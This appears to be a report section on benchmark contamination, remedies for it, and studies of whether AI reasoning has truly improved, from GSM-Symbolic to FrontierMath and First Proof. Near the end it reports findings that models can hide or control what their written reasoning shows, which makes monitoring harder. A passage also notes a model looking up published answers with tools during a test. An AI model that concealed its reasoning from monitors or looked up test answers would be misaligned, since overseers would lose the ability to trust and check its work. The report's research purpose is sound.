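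Public image test sets can leak into training data in the same way as text ones, because their questions, answers and captions are text. A model may learn the answer to a question about a diagram without seeing the diagram, which is one reason to run the test without images too. Selection among private variants also affects image scores, and Meta had another 16 such variants on Chatbot Arena's vision leaderboard.

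*MCP-Atlas* (2026), a test of tool use, has 500 public and 500 private tasks. On average, OpenAI's models scored 8.4 points higher on the public half, Google's 5.2, Anthropic's 4.8 and open models 3.8. Nearly every model did better on the public half, so it may be easier. That could explain about 4 points of each gap, leaving a similar amount of OpenAI's unexplained. *MCP-Atlas* treats the pattern as a reason to investigate further, not as evidence of contamination.

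Tools can also let a model find a published answer during the test, as happened on SWE‑bench Pro. Adding a feature can therefore raise a score meant to measure reasoning without improving the model's reasoning.

### Remedies and what they cost

*Benchmark Contamination* (2026) counts at least five kinds of contamination and concludes that a private test set, the most obvious remedy, addresses only one. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to find faulty questions, as critics did in SWE‑bench Pro. Testers usually still have to send the questions to the company whose model they are testing. Zhang and colleagues thought companies were unlikely to train on the questions but held a few back in case they did.

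Questions drawn from new material avoid contamination for a while, but they must be replaced constantly. *LiveClin* (2026) builds a monthly private test of 140 medical questions from newly published case reports, and clinicians check every item. A score near 50 percent on a test of that size has a margin of error of about eight points, so the monthly test would detect only large changes. Each new set may also be harder or easier than the last, so a rise from one month to the next means little unless older models take the new questions too.

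Variants of existing problems cost much less to produce, because a program can generate them by changing names and numbers. They also help researchers study how a model reasons. But Zhang and colleagues note that such programs cover only a small part of the possible problems, and developers can train on the variants they generate.

Outside testing addresses a different weakness, which is that companies choose their own settings when they test their models. Anthropic claimed 65 percent on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI averaged 55 percent over 16 runs and attributed the gap to differences in settings. It publishes full records of many of its runs and blocks bots from reading them, to keep them out of training data. Independent runs cannot remove contamination that is already in the model, and they cost money, which in Epoch AI's case comes mainly from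 philanthropic donations. Testers also change their harnesses, as ARC Prize did. On its *SWE-bench Verified* page, Epoch AI labels the benchmark flawed and reports a major upgrade to the harness in February 2026.

Combining many benchmarks helps if their faults are unrelated. Kearns argues that many separate measurements should give a better estimate of an ability even when each is flawed. The average will still be too high if a developer trains for all the popular tests at once.

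Another option is to concentrate on the hardest questions. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that these provide most of the remaining information once a test is partly saturated or contaminated. Spiesberger and colleagues' search gives this some support, since easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have an equivalent in the training data. But hard questions need checking first, because most of the SWE‑bench Verified tasks that were hard for o3 were faulty.

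In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes that every leaderboard publish an audit trail, including checks for leaks and a second score on any cleaner subset of questions. An audit trail takes less work than writing new tests, but it depends on disclosure by companies that benefit from high scores. None of the documents that *Benchmark Contamination* examined covered all five kinds.

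The best way to measure progress over time is to test old and new models in the same harness, on the same questions, written after all the models finished training. Companies would have to keep old models available, and someone would have to pay for the questions and the runs. Even then, the result would measure the change only on that kind of question.

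## Evidence that reasoning itself has improved

If leaked questions and practice on test formats can raise scores, models' reasoning may have improved less than their scores suggest. Three studies from 2024 and 2025 raised the best-known versions of this doubt. One changed the details of familiar problems, one made puzzles steadily larger, and one gave models without reasoning training many more attempts. Companies have since replaced every model in these studies, but the arguments about the results still affect how to interpret newer evidence.

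### Changed names, numbers and clauses

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh et al., 2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, into templates. Each template has blanks for names and numbers, and rules that keep the answer a whole number. The researchers, most of them at Apple, filled in each template 50 times to make 50 versions of the 100-question test. They also wrote versions with one or two extra conditions, and a version with an added clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. The table shows four of the 25 models.

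| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | One extra condition | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi‑3.5‑mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 64.8% | 44.8% | 22.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0% | 79.1% | 68.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT‑4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 93.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1‑preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 95.4% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesized that models were matching patterns from their training data rather than reasoning logically. They pointed out that Phi‑3.5‑mini's scores on the 50 versions differed by as much as 15 points, although every version required the same steps.

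Chance alone would produce about that much variation. If a model had a fixed 82 percent chance of answering each question correctly, its scores on 100-question tests would have a standard deviation of 3.8 points. Phi‑3.5‑mini's scores had a standard deviation of 3.4 points. The best and worst of 50 such scores typically lie about 15 points apart. The drop from the original questions is also uncertain because the original score comes from only 100 questions. In an appendix, Mirzadeh and colleagues defend their statistical test but concede that the drops are not significant under the assumptions their critics prefer.

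The extra conditions hardly changed o1‑preview's score but had a much larger effect on the small models. However, they also made the questions harder, and people make more mistakes on longer problems too.

The study's most convincing evidence comes from questions with irrelevant clauses. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190. OpenAI's o1‑mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. o1‑preview made a similar mistake with a shopping bill, taking 10 percent off today's prices because the question mentioned that prices had been lower last year. Two of the smaller models did no better when they were shown worked examples that ignored such clauses.

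Some of these questions are ambiguous. One asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some, and a pupil might well assume the donation matters. But the kiwi and price errors are plain mistakes. Such mistakes were also becoming less common, since o1‑preview scored 14 points higher than GPT‑4o on these questions.

### Puzzles of increasing size

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, another Apple team (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested models on four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks take 31 and ten take 1,023. The researchers ran each model 25 times at each size and checked every move with a simulator.

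"The Illusion of Thinking" compared reasoning models, such as DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, with versions that answered without long reasoning. The versions without long reasoning did as well or better on small puzzles, the reasoning models did better on medium ones, and both scored close to zero on large ones. As the puzzles neared the size at which the reasoning models failed, those models began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution method in the prompt made no difference.

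Lawsen (2025) raised two main objections in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus. First, some solutions were too long for the models' output limit. At about ten tokens a move, listing the moves for 13 disks takes around 80,000 tokens, and the limit was 64,000. Second, the study marked models wrong for failing to solve versions of another puzzle that have no solution. The puzzle involves ferrying actors and their agents across a river, which is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three. Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the 15-disk tower. They nearly always wrote a correct one, but there were too few trials for a reliable estimate.

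Shojaee and colleagues removed the impossible river puzzles and the towers of more than 12 disks. They replied that models began to fail at seven or eight disks, far below the output limit, and that with eight disks the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255. Lawsen had conceded in a revised version that the collapse came before the limit, and suggested that the models stopped early. But stopping early is a poor explanation for an early wrong move. The short program isn't strong evidence of reasoning either, because the standard solution is widely available online.

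However, a model's accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi can collapse suddenly without a sudden failure of understanding. A model that makes each move correctly 99 percent of the time would complete the five-disk tower 73 percent of the time, the eight-disk tower 8 percent of the time, and the ten-disk tower almost never. Shojaee and colleagues showed that DeepSeek R1 still failed when it always picked the most probable token, which rules out random sampling as the main cause but not a small, steady rate of error.

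The river-crossing puzzle is better evidence of weak reasoning. With three pairs, it takes only 11 moves. A model that got each move right 99 percent of the time would solve it about nine times in ten, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually made a mistake by about the fourth move. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that models had seen few examples of the puzzle in training. If so, the models of early 2025 depended heavily on having seen similar problems, even when the problem was short and the prompt gave all the rules.

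### Many attempts at one problem

The third doubt is whether reasoning training teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. This training uses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model trains on problems whose answers a program can check.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to distinguish the two with pass@*k*, which counts any success in *k* attempts. (This is a different team from the one behind MMMU‑Pro.) If the chance of success on one attempt is *p* and the attempts are independent:

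pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem 5 percent of the time has a 99.4 percent chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰) of solving it at least once in 100 attempts.

Suppose a test has two problems and a base model, one without the reinforcement learning, solves each 5 percent of the time. After training, it solves the first 90 percent of the time and the second never. The averages are:

| Attempts | Before training | After training |
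|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 45% |
| 10 | 40% | 50% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found that trained models did better than their base versions on a single attempt, but the base versions overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics set, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percent more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. The researchers concluded that training had made good solutions more frequent without adding new ways of reasoning.

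With so many attempts, a model may get some answers right by luck, so the team read the chains of thought for the hardest GSM8K problems the models had solved. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of its 25. The pattern was the same in programming, where lucky guesses rarely pass all the checks.

A later paper, *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), disputes the conclusion. It argues that most of this training is spent on problems for which pass@256 cannot rise. A model that solves a problem once in eight attempts already has an estimated pass@256 of almost 1 on that problem. More practice on it makes the model favour fewer kinds of solution, and the model can lose the ability to solve other problems as a result. In the paper's experiment, further training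 raised the single-attempt score only from 37.3 to 37.7 percent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent.

After training, the model solved some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it failed a larger number that the base model had solved. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems with no successes so far, pass@256 on difficult tests rose above the base model's. This is good evidence that a model can make real gains even when the total number of problems it solves falls. It doesn't prove that the base model was unable to solve the newly solved problems, because a model with a 0.5 percent chance of success per attempt would fail 256 times in a row about 28 percent of the time.

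*Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) reports a clearer case with mazes. The base model never solved the harder mazes in up to 512 attempts, but after training it solved about 10 percent of those with two turns.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers an explanation that fits both sides. A 20-step solution succeeds about once in 87 attempts if each step is correct 80 percent of the time. If training raises the reliability of each step to 95 percent, the success rate rises to 36 percent. The model has learned no new kind of step, but it can now solve problems that were practically out of reach. Researchers still disagree, and *AGPO* (2026), a May paper on training methods, describes this training as only amplifying correct solutions the base model could already produce.

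The pass@*k* results suggest that much of the gain in small open models was in reliability. But reliability is a large part of reasoning ability. Someone who receives 100 different answers, five of them right, still has to work out which five. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random typing would eventually produce a correct solution, given enough attempts. Their experiment compares one model before and after a single stage of training, so it does not measure progress between releases, which can also come from better base models. They found that training a model on a stronger model's solutions did extend the range of problems it could solve.

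### Mathematics with no answer to copy

Problems that are new to everyone give much better evidence. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six new problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school students, writing full proofs in ordinary language. Each scored 35 points out of 42, the minimum for a gold medal. Neither solved the sixth problem, which was also the hardest for the students.

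FrontierMath, a benchmark from Epoch AI, goes beyond school mathematics. Its problems are original and mostly unpublished, and those in Tier 4, the top level, are research-level. A program checks the final answer to each problem.

| Date | Model | Tier 4 score | Version of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | o4‑mini | 6.3% | Original |
| Late 2025 | GPT‑5 Pro | 13% | Original |
| Early 2026 | GPT‑5.4 Pro | 38% | Original |
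| July 2026 | GPT‑5.6 Sol | 83.0% | Corrected |
| September 2026 | GPT‑6 Astra | 97.6% | Corrected |

The first row comes from Wolf's *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (2025), and the last two come from OpenAI. 量子位 (QbitAI) reports in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) that Astra also solved the last problem that no AI system had solved before, and that Epoch AI considers the tier saturated.

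The jump in scores between early and mid-2026 is partly due to corrections to the benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), the June update corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed seven. If correct answers to all 19 had been marked wrong, a perfect model could have scored only about 60 percent on the old version. GPT‑5.4 Pro was therefore probably better than its score of 38 percent suggests, and the later improvement was probably less sudden than it appears. But the increase over the whole period is far too large for the corrections to explain.

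Leaked questions are a concern because OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the original 48 Tier 4 problems with their solutions. But Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT‑5.4 Pro solved 25 percent of those problems and 55 percent of the ones Epoch AI held back. The difference could be chance, but a leak would have led to a higher score on the problems OpenAI had. Astra's 97.6 percent means it missed one problem out of 41, so it must have solved nearly all the held-back problems too. Claude Fable 5 scored 87.8 percent, and its developer, Anthropic, had no such access.

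FrontierMath also helps answer the pass@*k* objection. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that when GPT‑5 Pro was tested, all earlier models together had solved only eight Tier 4 problems, counting every recorded attempt. Astra solved about 40 in a single run. Nobody gave the older models hundreds of attempts at every problem, so they might have solved a few more with that many. But the rise from eight problems to nearly the whole set suggests that newer models can solve problems their predecessors could not, and also solve familiar kinds more reliably.

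Open problems rule out copying more completely, because there is no existing answer to copy. With Astra's release, OpenAI published two results on prime numbers. Mathematicians had shown that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within 246 of each other, and Julia Stadlmann had recently reduced that distance to 240. Astra helped reduce it to 186. It also improved one term in a bound on unusually large gaps between primes, which had stood for more than 80 years.

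On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by a model that was not yet public. Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that the model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The manuscripts contain solutions to or progress on 372 of these problems, about 9 percent. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch. About 45 percent of the manuscripts came with code that lets a computer check the proof, the Xena Project reported in November.

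The 9 percent is not comparable with a benchmark score, because nobody knows how many of the 4,000 problems are feasible to solve. Some may have stayed open mainly because few people had tried them. The 372 also include partial progress. But leaked solutions cannot explain hundreds of new results, and most took only one prompt, so people were not guiding the model to each proof. The model may still have explored many approaches internally before writing one up.

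Anthropic's result of 2 December concerns the famous invariant subspace problem. A linear operator is a rule that transforms vectors while preserving addition and scaling. A subspace is invariant if the rule never moves a vector out of it. For example, rotating ordinary space around an axis leaves both the axis and the plane perpendicular to it invariant. The problem is whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional, separable complex Hilbert space has a closed invariant subspace other than zero and the whole space.

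According to the Spanish mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, an internal Anthropic model found a counterexample that settled a decades-old question in the negative, and the paper, signed by Claude, is only five pages long. Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers. Many specialists had worked on the question, so it is unlikely that it stayed open for lack of human effort.

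Companies choose which of these successes to announce. The nonprofit project First Proof (2026) provides a fairer sample, because nobody could choose which results to report after seeing them. It gave five systems ten research problems known to have solutions of at most 12 pages, allowed 24 hours without human help, and had thirty experts grade the anonymized answers. GPT‑6 Astra solved seven for a total of $36. ProofCouncil, an academic harness that uses Astra, solved nine for $1,888. Each had solved two fewer in the previous round. Ten problems are too few to estimate a success rate precisely.

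### From proofs to general reasoning

Mathematics is unusual in ways that suit current models. For example, a program can often check the work. If a model finds a correct proof in 5 percent of attempts, 100 attempts will almost certainly produce at least one, and a proof checker can identify it. But if a lawyer asks which clauses conflict in a 500-page contract, no program can identify the right answer among 100 attempts. The same underlying ability can therefore appear as a 99 percent success rate in mathematics and a 5 percent success rate in law.

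Mathematics is also easy to train on because its answers can be checked, and searching through many ideas helps with many problems. Finding a counterexample is an extreme case, since one successful construction settles the question no matter how many attempts failed. In First Proof's results, ProofCouncil spent about 50 times as much as Astra alone and solved two more problems, which shows the value of searching more.

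If better mathematics came entirely from better general reasoning, scores in other fields should rise with it. OpenAI's release figures for Astra show uneven gains:

| Test | GPT‑5.6 Sol | GPT‑6 Astra | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal‑Bench Science: scientific work at a command line | 22.4% | 64.6% | 42.2 |
| AutomationBench: office processes | 18.1% | 41.4% | 23.3 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83.0% | 97.6% | 14.6 |
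| GeneBench Pro: genetics | 32.3% | 37.1% | 4.8 |
| HealthBench Professional: medical answers | 60.5% | 63.4% | 2.9 |
| LifeSciBench: life sciences | 59.9% | 60.3% | 0.4 |

Points on different tests are not equivalent, and the last three also depend on specialist knowledge. But Astra's gains clearly extend beyond mathematics, as its success on the unfamiliar games of ARC‑AGI‑3 also suggests. Its gains in biology and medicine were small, so a model that can prove new theorems may not have improved equally at everything that requires thought.

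Deveci and Ataman found that scores on tests of the same type of reasoning tend to rise together, but usually fall again when a harder test is introduced. They suspect that apparent reasoning ability depends heavily on test design. Low scores on a new test are weak evidence for this, because designers choose questions that current models fail.

Even within logic, models have odd weaknesses. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) tested 24 models released since late 2024 on ProofGrid, a set of 15 tasks in which models write, check and repair short proofs. The proofs use abstract symbols, so knowledge of mathematics hardly helps, and a program checks every step. The best models did well on the basic tasks, but the hardest tasks remained far from solved, including some that no model could do at all.

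Models also contradicted themselves. Arkoudas and Batzoglou found that even top models could write a proof containing a faulty step and then reject the same step when shown it alone. For example, a model might conclude that it rained because rain cancels the match and the match was cancelled. This suggests that models can learn a rule of logic without applying it consistently. A test that checks only final answers would often miss this problem.

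First Proof's reviewers found weaknesses in citation and writing, the less formal parts of the work. Only four of Astra's ten solutions cited earlier research adequately, and a third of ProofCouncil's answers received negative average scores for how they were written. Poor citation makes originality harder to judge, because a proof may rely on an existing idea without crediting it.

The gap is larger where experts have to use judgment. *TASTE* (2026), by Baig, Joren and Benton, asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. The best model agreed with experts' labels on 60 percent of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77 percent for people. With so few pairs, 60 percent is barely distinguishable from guessing. In November, Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models, and GPT‑6.2 Astra scored below chance. Experts may disagree for good reasons too, but this test shows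 no sign of the rapid progress seen in mathematics. METR also found that models fell short of people at grading philosophical arguments.

### Reasoning without visible steps

Many of these studies rely on reading what a model writes before it answers. Yue and colleagues used chains of thought to separate sound solutions from lucky guesses, and Shojaee and colleagues counted tokens to measure effort. Both methods work less well if a model can reason without writing the steps down.

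A model can reason without writing out its steps because it processes each token through many layers, and later layers can use the results of earlier ones. A model asked for 17 × 24 + 9 might work out 408 internally and write only 417. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling, when asked, what their written reasoning shows.

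OpenAI found that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT‑5.6 Sol's, partly because Astra could solve problems in fewer written steps. Astra still seemed to have difficulty hiding the reasoning it needed for complex tasks. Written steps therefore remain informative for hard problems, but a short chain of thought no longer means that a model did little reasoning.

This makes several common comparisons harder to interpret. A test with reasoning "turned off" may still measure a good deal of reasoning, so the gap between the two settings understates how much the model reasons. Two models limited to the same number of tokens may do very different amounts of work. A correct answer with no working could come from calculation or memory. Changing the numbers can help distinguish calculation from memory, since a model that only remembered 417 would fail on 38 × 67 + 15. For research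 problems, the nearest equivalent is an unanswered question. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes a new benchmark of 68 such questions, all open as of August 2026, each requiring a computer-checkable proof or disproof.
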